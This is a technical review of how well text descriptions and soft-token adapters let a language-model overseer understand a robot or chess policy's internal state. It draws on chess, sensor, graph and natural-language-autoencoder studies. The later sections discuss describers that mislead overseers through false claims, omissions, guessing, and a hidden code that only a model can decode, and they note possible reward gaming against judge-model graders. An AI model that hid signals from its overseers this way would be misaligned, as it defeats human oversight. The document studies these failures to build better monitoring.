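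QUEEN is more informative about how soft tokens compare with cross-attention. Bhaskar and colleagues built a version with 64 soft tokens, one for each square. With SmolLM3, it came within 0.2 percentage points of cross-attention on the first three kinds of question and scored 93.2% against 96.1% on the hardest. Other language models showed much larger gaps on the hardest questions, but those soft-token runs stopped early. Bhaskar and colleagues call cross-attention clearly better, which is a bit strong for a difference of about three points. The cross-attention blocks have 470 million trainable parameters, while the soft-token version has 83 million.

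The soft-token version has the advantage of not needing new layers in the language model, but it gave poor results until Bhaskar and colleagues let the model's own weights change slightly. Cross-attention did not require this, so an engineer who wants to leave those weights alone has some reason to prefer it.

### Choices in building an adapter

None of these studies compares a linear adapter with a deeper one on the same task. The best indirect evidence comes from how Lee and colleagues prepared their adapters. To move an adapter from one language model to another, they fitted a linear map (plus a constant) from the first model's word embeddings to the second's. Although the two models shared about 95,000 tokens, the map left 77% to 89% of the squared length of the embeddings unexplained. A linear map from a chess or robot network, which never learned words, is unlikely to fit any better.

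Soft tokens don't need to match the embeddings of real words. In one of Lee and colleagues' finished systems, they were no closer to any word in the vocabulary than random vectors were. A linear adapter may therefore be good enough if the facts that matter are easy to read from the activations. With only a few hundred robot runs to learn from, it would also be less likely than a nonlinear adapter to memorise them.

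An adapter's size depends as much on the size of its output as on its depth. A single linear layer from 1,024 activations to 32 soft tokens of width 5,120 has 168 million weights. A linear layer that produces only one soft token has about 5 million, and the same layer can be applied to many parts of the state in turn. Lee and colleagues' adapter processes each patch of an image separately in this way.

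**One soft token or many.** The natural choice is one soft token for each existing part of the state, such as an image patch or a square of the board. For the arm, it could be one for each step of the predicted future, which would preserve the order of events and let the overseer work out whether the gripper closes before or after it reaches the bag. Harini and colleagues' chess system compresses more, starting from a single vector of 1,024 numbers for the whole board, while Bhaskar and colleagues' Leela network keeps a vector of that size for each of the 64 squares. Harini and colleagues don't explain how they get the single vector from their closely related network. Their Go version keeps all 361 points of the board separate.

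A robot policy can have hundreds of vectors at each layer, which may be too many for the prompt. A resampler reduces them to a fixed number. *World Tokens* (2026) describes one that passes information in the opposite direction, from a vision-language model to the part of a robot policy that produces actions. Its learned queries collect information from the whole sequence through cross-attention, and it outputs one vector per query, regardless of the sequence's length. Like any adapter, a resampler could easily drop a detail, such as the edge of a bag, if no training question concerned it.

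**Frozen or tuned language model.** A language model is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed. *The Mouth is Not the Brain* (2026) argues for freezing the language model, using a system that connects a model of tabular data to GPT-2, a small, old language model. GPT-2 receives only soft tokens, not the data, so any difference in content between two of its texts should come from the other model. This would help someone investigating an overseer. If the instruction is the same for two grasps and the verdicts differ, the soft tokens must have caused the difference, as long as the language model doesn't choose its words at random. A frozen overseer also keeps its general ability to follow instructions.

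Tuning the language model can produce a better fit, and both chess teams eventually did it. Lee and colleagues kept their language models frozen, and their systems worked well on many tasks. But their image encoder had already been used with another language model, so its output was probably easier to connect than a chess engine's. An arm controller seems closer to the chess engine in this respect.

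Soft tokens can change how a language model behaves even when its weights are frozen. Lee and colleagues first trained their adapters on answers with no written reasoning before them. With the resulting soft tokens in their input, the language models reasoned less often, even in a mode that calls for reasoning. The smallest model reasoned in only 19% of its answers to one set of questions. A round of reinforcement learning on the adapter reversed most of this effect. If the same thing happened in an overseer, the lack of reasoning could be mistaken for a quick and confident verdict.

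Lee and colleagues trained on conversations about single images. When they asked GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model, to compare several images, it scored only 1.8 percentage points higher than it did without any images. It gave no usable answer in 44.5% of cases, compared with 1.7% without images.

They then trained the adapter on 1,000 examples of one such task, matching points between two pictures. Accuracy rose from 26% to 56%, with the two pictures pasted into one image for the test. The encoder and the language model hadn't changed, so the encoder's output must already have contained the necessary information, but the adapter hadn't delivered it in a usable form. Accuracy on the other tasks didn't fall. This suggests an engineer can add questions about new kinds of failure later, provided someone has thought of those failures.

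### Larger language models

Lee and colleagues used the same image encoder and an adapter of about 50 million parameters with six language models of very different sizes. They tested the resulting models on MMMU-Pro, which has difficult questions about pictures from many academic subjects, and on BLINK, which tests simpler perception, such as which of two points is closer to the camera.

| Language model | Parameters | MMMU-Pro (% correct) | BLINK, single images (% correct) |
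|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 43.4 | 52.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 550 billion | 56.9 | 56.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 743 billion | 56.8 | 50.9 |

On MMMU-Pro, accuracy rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off within the Qwen3 family. The two largest models scored about 12 points higher, but the comparison isn't controlled, because they were trained differently and could reason for much longer before answering. Most of the results also come from a single training run. Some of the larger models' lead doesn't come from using the images, since GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without any, nearly as much as Qwen3-14B scored with them.

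Size helped less on BLINK, where GLM-5.2 did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B and guessing alone gives about 42%. A larger language model seems to reason better about the adapter's output, but it doesn't get much more detail out of it. If an overseer can't tell an edge grasp from a middle grasp, a better adapter or better training questions will probably help more than a larger language model. A larger model is worth trying if the overseer can tell the grasps apart but misjudges which one the instruction allows.

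How much the language model can gain may also depend on the policy. Harini and colleagues paired language models of 4 and 14 billion parameters with several Leela chess networks. The larger model's extra improvement over the smaller one was two to three times as great when the chess network was a transformer, like the language models, as when it was an older, convolutional network. The transformers were also larger and stronger players, so the cause is uncertain. Many robot policies still use convolutional networks for at least part of their processing, and testing a small language model first would be sensible for those.

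## Measuring how much the text leaves out

A translator and an adapter both compute something from the policy's state, and neither can add information about the world by doing so. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. If $X$ is the state, $Y$ is the answer to a question such as which grasp the arm will use, and $t(X)$ is the text or the soft tokens, then

$$I(t(X); Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

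The mutual information $I$ between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. An interface can keep or lose the state's information about the grasp, but it can add information only from another source, such as the object detector that supplies the bag's location to a template.

### Information that a reader can use

Mutual information doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted encrypted messages. They contain the opponent's plans, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing from them.

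They therefore define information relative to a reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of prediction rules the reader is able to use, where a rule $f$ takes an input and gives a probability to each possible answer. The uncertainty that remains after reading $X$ is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \text{average of } -\log_2 f[X](Y)$$

and the usable information is the amount by which $X$ lowers it:

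$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Suppose that half of all grasps are middle grasps. Without any input, the overseer can only assign a 50% probability to each type of grasp, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Given the bag's position and 64 rows of gripper coordinates, it might assign 60% to the correct type every time. That leaves 0.74 bits of uncertainty, so the overseer could use 0.26 bits of information from the coordinates and position. A program could work out from the same numbers that the gripper will close on the middle of the bag, and print that. If the overseer then assigns 95% to the correct type, the usable information is 0.93 bits. The printed line contains much less information than the coordinates, but the overseer can use more than three times as much of it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature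 can make existing information more usable, although it doesn't create information.

An engineer who already has a text interface will want to know what soft tokens would add to it. *Conditional probing* (2021) defines this as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(S \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, S)$$

where $B$ is the baseline, here the text, and $S$ is the addition. The reader who gets only the baseline also gets a constant in place of $S$, such as a vector of zeros, so that the two readers differ only in what they receive.

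### Counting the bits

In the chess system of Harini and colleagues, the adapter's input is 1,024 activations of 16 bits each, or 16,384 bits in total. The engine's printed reply averages about 150 tokens from a vocabulary of about 152,000. Each token can carry at most $\log_2 152{,}000 \approx 17.2$ bits, so an average reply can carry at most about 2,580 bits, less than a sixth of the size of the activations. The 32 soft tokens consist of 163,840 numbers, which can hold 2.6 million bits, but at most 16,384 bits can come from the engine.

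These figures are only upper limits, so they make a weaker case for soft tokens than they seem to. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so the placement of the pieces takes at most $64 \times \log_2 13 \approx 237$ bits. Whose turn it is and a few other details add slightly more. The engine computes its activations from the position alone, so they carry at most about 250 bits of information, even though they have room for 16,384. A 150-token reply has room for ten times that information.

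The engine's printout uses very little of this capacity. If it lists five of 30 legal moves in order, with a probability and a value for each to two decimal places, the choice of moves takes 24 bits and the numbers take about 72, for a total of under 100 bits.

In both versions of the chess system, the language model can also get the board position as text, in FEN. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a network's representation of a sentence contains no more information about its grammar than the sentence does. Likewise, the engine's activations contain no information about a puzzle's difficulty that isn't in the position. If the soft tokens help, it is because the engine has already done analysis that the language model can't do for itself.

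The count is different for the robot arm, because a camera image can consist of hundreds of thousands of numbers and no 150-token description can preserve them all. If the overseer doesn't receive the image, whatever the text omits is lost to it in the strict sense. But whether the arm is going for the edge or the middle is a single bit, which fits in even a short text, and making the text longer doesn't guarantee that it's included.

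### The chess comparison

Harini and colleagues trained two versions of their system with the same 14-billion-parameter language model, engine, task data, rewards and prompts. Both versions received a printout from the engine whenever they queried it, and one also received 32 soft tokens. Harini and colleagues call the difference in scores the verbalization debt.

The system was tested on six tasks. In two of them, it had to predict the move a human player of a given rating had made. One used ordinary online games, and the other used unusual ones: grandmaster games, games in which a player was short of time, and games between players of very different ratings. In two more, it had to rank puzzles, first by how hard people had found them and then by users' votes on how interesting they were. Both rankings were scored by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random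 one. In the last two, it had to explain single moves and write commentary on whole games. The explanations got a BLEU-2 score, which measures how many words and pairs of words they share with human explanations. GPT-4o graded the commentary from 0 to 1.

The table gives the results for these two systems, in the fourth and last rows, together with four controls.

| What the language model received | Ordinary moves (%) | Unusual moves (%) | Difficulty | Interest | Explanations | Commentary |
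|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engine | 34 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 16.1 | 0.13 |
| Soft tokens from a board encoder | 39 | 28 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 23.1 | 0.29 |
| Engine's text, no training | 39 | 33 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 18.8 | 0.15 |
| Engine's text | 45 | 39 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 33.2 | 0.40 |
| Engine's soft tokens | 53 | 48 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 45.2 | 0.73 |
| Engine's text and soft tokens | 53 | 49 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 45.8 | 0.75 |

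The gap is smallest for ordinary moves, at 8 percentage points, because people often play one of the engine's top moves, which the printout lists. The text also gives a partial clue to a puzzle's difficulty, since harder puzzles tend to have longer solutions. For interest, the text-only system did hardly better than chance, while the soft tokens raised the correlation to 0.52.

The two systems also used the engine differently. GPT-4o sorted 500 episodes per task by strategy. On every task, the text-only system adopted the engine's first choice in 62% to 76% of episodes, which is a poor way to predict a weak player's moves. When predicting human moves, the system with soft tokens most often consulted the engine and then chose a different move. Harini and colleagues think the text-only system relied on the engine because its summary contained too little information to support a better strategy.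 But training can also reinforce a habit that is hard to unlearn. If that happened here, part of the debt comes from how this system learned rather than from what the text left out.

**Larger language models.** Harini and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Across the three sizes tested, a larger model didn't make up for the missing soft tokens. The smallest model with soft tokens beat the largest with text alone on all six tasks. The debt for ordinary moves stayed at 8 or 9 points at every size, while the debt for interest grew from 0.33 at 4 billion parameters to 0.44 at 14 billion.

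A much larger language model made up for some of the missing information. GPT-5.1 queried the engine through a text tool that returned the five best moves with their likely continuations. Without any training on the tasks, it scored 0.55 for commentary, closing over two fifths of the gap between 0.40 and 0.75. It also did slightly better than the trained text-only system on difficulty and explanations. How much usable information the text leaves out therefore depends on the model reading it, as the definition of usable information would suggest. On the interest task, however, GPT-5.1 scored only 0.10.

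The same method worked with KataGo, a Go engine, for predicting human moves. After training on only 8,000 positions, the 14-billion-parameter system with soft tokens matched 48% of weaker players' moves and 50% of stronger players' moves, while the text-only system matched 36% and 39%. The gap was 8 or 9 percentage points for the two smaller language models. This shows that the result isn't peculiar to one chess engine, but Harini and colleagues tried only this one task in Go, and it is the kind of task on which the text left out the least in chess.

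Harini and colleagues also recruited club chess players with a rating of at least 1700 and kept the 12 who were good at telling people from machines. These players compared commentary from the two systems on 15 positions. They preferred the soft-token system in 72% of the 180 comparisons and had no preference in another 10%. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the soft-token system 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, and the text-only system 3.2 for accuracy and 2.5 for insight. Harini and colleagues describe the two systems' factual accuracy as comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.1-point difference in the players' accuracy ratings.

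After reading a commentary, the players also estimated who was winning and by how much. This part of the study is probably the closest to oversight, since it tests whether a description gives its reader a correct picture of the situation. In simple positions, the players' estimates correlated with Stockfish's at 0.82 for the soft-token system and 0.79 for the text-only one. In complex positions, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28, compared with 0.15 without any commentary. Each level of complexity had only five positions, so the figures could easily change with a different selection.

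Both systems gave the players only ordinary sentences. If the sentences written with the help of soft tokens gave them a much better picture of a complex position, then words can convey much of what the engine's printout omits.

In a separate test, the players watched clips of ten half-moves and had to pick out the machine. They were right 39% of the time for the soft-token system and 72% for the text-only one. Twelve players judged ten clips each, so there were only 120 judgments across all the systems. Training rewarded the soft-token system for predicting human moves, although Harini and colleagues write that it had no supervision from such moves and attribute its human-like play to the engine's internal state. The engine's state therefore can't be the only source of the human style. The comparison still holds because the text-only system got the same reward.

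### What the controls rule out

The language model could have learned chess from the task data and gained little from the engine. The system without an engine tests this possibility. It did worse than the text-only system on every task, and on most tasks it did no better than an untrained language model that could query the engine.

Soft tokens might also help just by giving the language model more input to compute with. To test this, Harini and colleagues filled the same 32 places with the output of ChessCLIP, a network that encodes the board but doesn't evaluate moves. The ChessCLIP tokens did worse than the engine's text on everything except interest, where both were close to zero. The benefit seems to require the engine's analysis, not just a learned encoding of the board.

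Another control kept the engine but, during training, replaced some of the soft tokens with those that other, randomly chosen positions had in the same places. With eight of the 32 replaced, scores fell from 0.52 to 0.38 for interest and from 0.75 to 0.63 for commentary. On all four tasks tested, this removed roughly a third of the advantage over text. Harini and colleagues describe this as a collapse towards the text-only system, but they replaced at most eight tokens, and scores were still well above the text-only level.

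They also tested whether the printout was just badly worded. A program filled in three lines on how much a move lost, what the engine preferred, and what the best alternative was. These scored 29.4 for explanations and 0.31 for commentary. When GPT-5 rewrote them in better prose, the scores rose to 32.1 and 0.39, nearly matching those of the trained text-only system. Better wording helped a little, but GPT-5 could only rephrase the analysis in the three lines.

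The better system in the main comparison received both text and soft tokens, but little of its advantage depended on having both. A system that received soft tokens alone scored at most 0.02 lower on the correlations and the commentary grade, and less than a point lower on the other tasks. The text mainly helped the language model keep track of the board.

### What the comparison leaves open

The chess study measures how much one kind of text, a list of moves with numbers, leaves out. Harini and colleagues argue that a puzzle's interest depends on how the engine's probabilities and values are spread over the candidate moves, and that no printed output carries this information. But a program could print those probabilities and values for all 30 or so legal moves. The study doesn't include that version. It also doesn't include a trained description of the hidden activations, or concept scores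 like those of Kim, Goh and colleagues, which made GPT-4o's chess comments more accurate without any soft tokens. Any of these might supply much of the missing information.

The training wasn't quite equal either, because the text-only system had no counterpart to the adapter's first training stage. The questions in that stage don't cover difficulty or interest, so the extra training can't explain the whole result. But it gave the system with the adapter a large trained component and a lot of practice with the engine's analysis. A fairer control would train the text-only system on written analyses of that stage's 5 million positions.

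Harini and colleagues report that the extra stage took only one or two GPU-hours, which would mean the two systems used nearly the same amount of compute. The GPU-hour figure can't be right for the roughly 10 million training examples they list. Even at 50 tokens per example, the forward passes alone would take a 14-billion-parameter model about 12 hours on one of their A100s running at its theoretical peak.

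Harini and colleagues also trained a two-layer network to predict the answers directly from the engine's activations. It performed poorly, matching only 14% of human moves and reaching correlations of 0.15 for difficulty and −0.07 for interest. Yet the soft tokens, which come from the same activations, raised the language model's correlation for interest from 0.08 to 0.52.

Usable information offers one explanation. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something but be of little use to a given reader if it encodes that information in a highly nonlinear form. The adapter and the language model together are a far more powerful reader than a network with 0.7 million parameters.

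Another is that the language model had other inputs to combine with the activations. It received the puzzle's solution and the player's rating, and it could query the engine about later positions. The small network apparently had only the activations. In the chips example, suppose half the instructions ask for intact chips and half for the most secure grip. A network that reads the upcoming grasp perfectly but doesn't receive the instruction can only guess whether the grasp is acceptable, while an overseer with both could always judge correctly.

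The small network may also have been a bad test. Harini and colleagues' linear probes could usually recover the best move two half-moves ahead from the same layer, so the engine's current preferred move should be easy to read there too. Stockfish's preferred move matches what people play 39% of the time, so a network that had only learned to repeat the engine's preferred move should score near that. The small network scored 14%. It would be sensible to check that a probe can recover something the activations are known to contain before concluding from its failure that a robot policy doesn't represent the bag.

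For commentary, GPT-4o's grade was both the training reward and the final measure, so a system could have learned to score well without getting better at the task. BLEU-2 also favoured the soft tokens for commentary, by 58.0 to 33.2, but one description of the training includes it in the reward too. Better evidence comes from the versions tested before reinforcement learning, which the judge's grades had not shaped. They scored 0.58 with soft tokens and 0.32 without, a gap already three quarters of its final size. The players' preferences also favoured the soft tokens.

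Some of the reported scores are inconsistent. For the unusual moves, the main results give the soft-token system 49%, but a detailed table gives 57% for grandmaster games, 54% for players short of time and 60% for mismatched players, an average of 57%. The estimate of how much the text leaves out on that task is therefore either 10 points or 18. The difficulty score appears as both 0.71 and 0.67, and the explanation score as both 45.8 and 50.3. One cell in the puzzle results still contains a placeholder. None of these problems reverses a comparison, but the direction of the results and the very large gaps are more reliable than the exact estimates of how much the text leaves out.

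### Sensor readings and graphs

Two studies of data other than a policy's internal state also found large advantages for soft tokens over text. In both, the text contained practically everything the encoder received, so the gaps mostly reflect how well a language model can use the text.

*OpenTSLM* (2025) compares ways of giving medical and motion sensor readings to small language models. One version writes the readings as digits and fine-tunes the language model on them. Another uses a trained encoder to turn them into soft tokens. Both are scored by macro-F1, which combines the share of each class's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, then averages over the classes. For recognising activities such as walking from 2.56 seconds of movement, the best scores were 60.4 with digits and 65.4 with soft tokens. For classifying sleep stages from 30 seconds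 of brain activity, they were 9.1 with digits and 69.9 with soft tokens.

With five sleep stages, a score of 9.1 is about what a model might get by giving the same answer every time. The text version had in effect stopped doing the task, so the 61-point gap is a poor measure of what a working text interface would lose. Heart recordings went even worse. Ten seconds of a 12-lead recording (12 signals) came to 80,000 tokens as digits, and training ran out of memory. Printing thousands of raw activations for a robot arm would probably fail in the same way.

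The smallest language model in the study, with 270 million parameters, gave the opposite result. On activities it scored 40.7 with digits and 1.4 with soft tokens. *OpenTSLM* attributes the poor results of small models to soft tokens filling up their limited context. That seems unlikely here, because the same readings take up more room as digits. The model reached 57.8 with cross-attention, so it could use the sensor data in another form. An engineer who compared only digits and soft tokens on this model could have concluded that text was better than embeddings.

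The best-known early comparison for graphs, which are networks of points and connections, is GraphToken. In *Let Your Graph Do the Talking*, Perozzi, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder to turn a graph into soft tokens for a frozen language model. The model counted a graph's points correctly 99.6% of the time with soft tokens and at best 27.6% of the time with a written description. It counted the connections at a given point correctly 96.2% of the time with soft tokens and 29.2% with a written description.

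The comparison is uneven because the encoder was trained on these questions, while the text versions only had different prompts. The prompt alone can matter considerably. *Talk like a Graph* (2023) reports that how a graph is written as text significantly affects a language model's answers, much as the choice of notation does in chess.

Perozzi and colleagues included a control that would also be useful for overseers. They trained soft tokens that were the same for every graph and so contained no information about any of them. These tokens reached 83.2% accuracy on whether a graph contains a loop, because 82% of the graphs contained one. The best written description scored 76.0% and the encoder 95.6%. The encoder beat text by almost 20 points, but more than a third of that gain requires no information about the graph. *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph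 Instruction Tuning* (2026) continues the work on such encoders, using each soft token to represent one point in a neighbourhood of the graph.

### Measuring the debt for an overseer

For the bag of chips, an engineer could train one overseer with text and a constant set of soft tokens, and another with the same text and the real soft tokens. Both should be trained on the same labelled runs, including any used to train the adapter. A third overseer, trained with only the constant soft tokens, would show how much accuracy comes from guessing the more common answer.

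The comparison is worth repeating with better text. Suppose a template gives the overseer 0.60 usable bits about the grasp, and adding soft tokens raises this to 0.85, so the debt is 0.25 bits. If a trained narrator reaches 0.80 bits without soft tokens, the template caused four fifths of the debt, and a readable interface could recover that part.

The engineer should ask separately about the kind of grasp, the step at which the gripper closes and whether the instruction allows the grasp, because the gap in the chess results varied so much from task to task. A few hundred runs may be too few to detect small differences. With 100 test grasps per overseer and accuracies near 50%, a gap of 8 points, like the one for ordinary chess moves, is about the size of the random error.

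The proportion of bad grasps in the test set matters even more. If 10 grasps in 1,000 would crush the bag, the total uncertainty about whether a given grasp will crush it is only 0.08 bits. A text that never mentions crushing can't lose more than that on average, so the omission would look negligible. In a test set where half of the grasps crush the bag, the same text could lose up to one bit per grasp.

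## Checking that the text is true and readable

A description can help an overseer score well and still mislead a person who reads it. Suppose the arm is about to take the bag of chips by the middle. A describer could write that the gripper is heading for the top edge, which is false. It could write only that the arm is picking up a bag, which leaves out where the arm will grasp it. It could write "middle" because most grasps in its training data were middle grasps, in which case the sentence would be true but would reflect the describer's guess instead of the policy's state. Or it could write that the arm descends "smoothly" before every middle grasp and "steadily" before every edge grasp, a code that another model could learn but a person wouldn't notice. Each of these failures needs its own test, because a test for one will usually miss the others.

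### False claims

Many of a describer's claims about a language model's activations are easy to check, because the researchers still have the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another language model split the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder into separate claims and judge each one against that text. False claims were common and didn't become rarer with further training, though most of them were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details.

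Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading the descriptions for their themes, and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. When they described the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. This advice is less helpful for the chips, because the overseer needs a detail, and the camera already shows the theme, which is that a gripper is approaching a bag. An engineer could describe several consecutive planning steps and count how often "middle" comes up, but a describer biased towards writing "middle" would repeat it at every step.

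Another check uses the reconstructor and doesn't require the original text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results for individual texts were too noisy to tell whether a given claim was true.

All of these results concern claims about the model's input text. Claims about what the model infers from that text are harder to check, and their error rate could be higher or lower. Similarly, a recording of the arm can show whether the gripper was open, but not whether the policy predicted that the bag would be further to the left.

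Training can reduce the number of false claims, but it can also make descriptions vague. This happened in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) when a describer was rewarded throughout training for claims that a judge model found to be true and penalised for false ones. One source text was an announcement from a Korean language programme that offered Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary describer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The describer trained with the reward and penalty avoided the mistake by writing about an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

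Adding the reward only for a short final phase worked much better. Accuracy rose substantially, and vagueness increased only from 3.2 to 3.6 on a judge model's scale. But the describer also became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. An engineer who sees the error rate fall should therefore check whether the describer is leaving more out.

### Omissions

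Counting omissions requires deciding in advance what the description should contain. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, prepared a question about the gist of each source text and another about a detail. Their describer turned an activation into text without access to the questions, and a separate model then answered them from that text alone. For a sentence about who hosted the 2002 Directors Guild of America Awards, the description "an award ceremony was held" could be enough to answer the question about the gist but would not identify the host.

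It matters that the describer doesn't receive the question. If it did, a wrong answer could mean either that it failed to read the activation or that it read the activation but answered badly, and a right answer could be a plausible guess.

Zhao and colleagues trained their describer to write texts that led to good answers. One version's score rose from 0.36 to 0.64 out of 1 on gist and from 0.46 to 0.64 on details, so much of the content was still missing after training. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the model that graded the final answers had also supplied the training reward. The text also became harder to read, with the share of outputs containing heavy repetition rising from 0.5% to 30%.

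More training on reconstruction may not restore the missing content. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed how a model had solved a mathematics problem and the period in which a book passage was written. Both scores rose early in training and then fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. A likely reason is the same one that would make the arm's describer report the height and not the grasp. An engineer choosing between saved versions of a describer should compare how well they report the facts the overseer needs.

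### The describer's own guess

The standard test for guessing is an input-only baseline, a model that gets the policy's inputs but not its internal state. If this baseline describes the policy as well as the describer does, the descriptions are no evidence that the describer learned anything from the activations.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to two methods older than the autoencoders. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified language model and prompts it to continue. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% correct and Patchscopes 38%. The same model given only the input text and the question also reached 64%. With Ministral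 8B, this text-only baseline scored 68%, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues then tested what happens when only one of the two models has learned a fact. They invented people with made-up home countries, foods and hobbies, and trained only the model under study on these facts. Neither method recovered any of them. In the reverse experiment, only the describer had learned the facts, so a faithful description would not have included them. LIT still gave the describer's facts in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the category, and Patchscopes gave them in 24% to 50%. Chance explains some of these matches, because each category had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes got many attempts at each question, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the higher figures.

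These experiments didn't include natural language autoencoders, which did better on a similar test. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used three copies of each of four open language models. Each copy was fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever writing it. All three copies read the same prompts, which contained none of the secret words, and a describer trained only on the original model described their internal states. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12% to 25% of the positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A describer guessing from the text would have produced the same descriptions for all three copies.

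An engineer could copy this design by keeping the input fixed and changing the policy. One version of the arm's policy would learn only from the edge grasps and another only from the middle grasps. Both would then get the same camera image. If the describer reads the activations, it should describe the two versions differently.

The baseline also depends on which model gets the input. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, a book's period and a writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate using descriptions of its own activations than using the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with the text alone than Qwen3-8B was with either input. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour and found that several ways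 of reading activations, including these autoencoders, gave no improvement over reading the transcript.

For the chips, the baseline would get the camera image, the joint readings and the instruction. A correct guess from these can still help the overseer. But the guesses reflect what the arm usually does, so they are most likely to be wrong on the unusual runs that the overseer is meant to catch.

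### Wording that only a model can decode

A high reconstruction score shows that the reconstructor can recover the information from the text, but a person may not be able to. Suppose an arm's activations have two numbers, one for height and one for the grasp. The describer reports the height in plain words but signals the grasp by using either "smoothly" or "steadily". If the reconstructor learns to recover both numbers, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1, even though a human reader learns only the height.

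Paraphrasing would expose this code. If a paraphraser writes "smoothly" every time, the reconstructor always predicts a middle grasp and is wrong half the time. Each wrong prediction gives 1 instead of −1, a squared error of 4, so the average squared error is 2. The total variation is 10, so the FVE falls from 1 to 0.8, even though a person would understand the text equally well.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their snippets and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and that the drop didn't grow during training. They conclude there is little evidence of a hidden code. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but condensing also removes ordinary content. These tests would miss a code based on the choice of facts. For example, if a describer mentioned the colour of the bag only before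 a middle grasp, a good paraphrase would preserve that signal.

A description can also help the reconstructor without informing the reader by quoting the source text. Bazzani and Mossing built a describer that received the activations at 12 consecutive positions instead of one. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. The reconstructor starts from the model's own early layers, so it can repeat much of the computation that produced the activation when it processes the quoted words. A person who reads the quotation learns what text the model received but not how the model interpreted it.

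To test how much quotation could contribute, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the source text, without any description. Its FVE was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Quoted words could therefore account for most of the score, although quotations need not come from the last 12 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major issue for now, because the descriptions remained about as useful as the ordinary ones on most of their tests, and more useful for dating books. That seems reasonable because those tests measure what a reader can learn from the descriptions. But it also means FVE alone is a poor way to compare the two describers.

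In an extreme case, a describer for a chess engine could write out the board, and a reconstructor built from the engine could then recover the activations perfectly, even though the description would contain nothing about which move the engine prefers. An engineer can guard against this by training a second reconstructor on the input alone and reporting how much the description adds to its score.

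### Identifying a state and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation, even if the text is readable. They imagine describing a state as active on words such as "sorry", then adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor can use the first part to identify which activation to rebuild. The second part is an explanation, because it concerns what the state does, but it counts in the text's favor only if it brings the reconstruction closer to the original. A false explanation that improved the reconstruction equally would count just as much.

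The deletion experiment supports this. False claims related to the source text helped reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did, as one would expect if the score rewards wording that reconstructs to roughly the right activation, whether or not the wording is true. In the chips example, a description might state that the gripper is aiming for the middle of the bag to get a secure grip. Good reconstruction would be some evidence that the gripper is aiming there, but the cause could equally be an error in the policy's estimate of where the edge is.

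The best reply comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and tested the effect on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model by adding the difference between the results to its activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

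In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model with the difference made odd numbers more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a particular answer more likely. But the effect is fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

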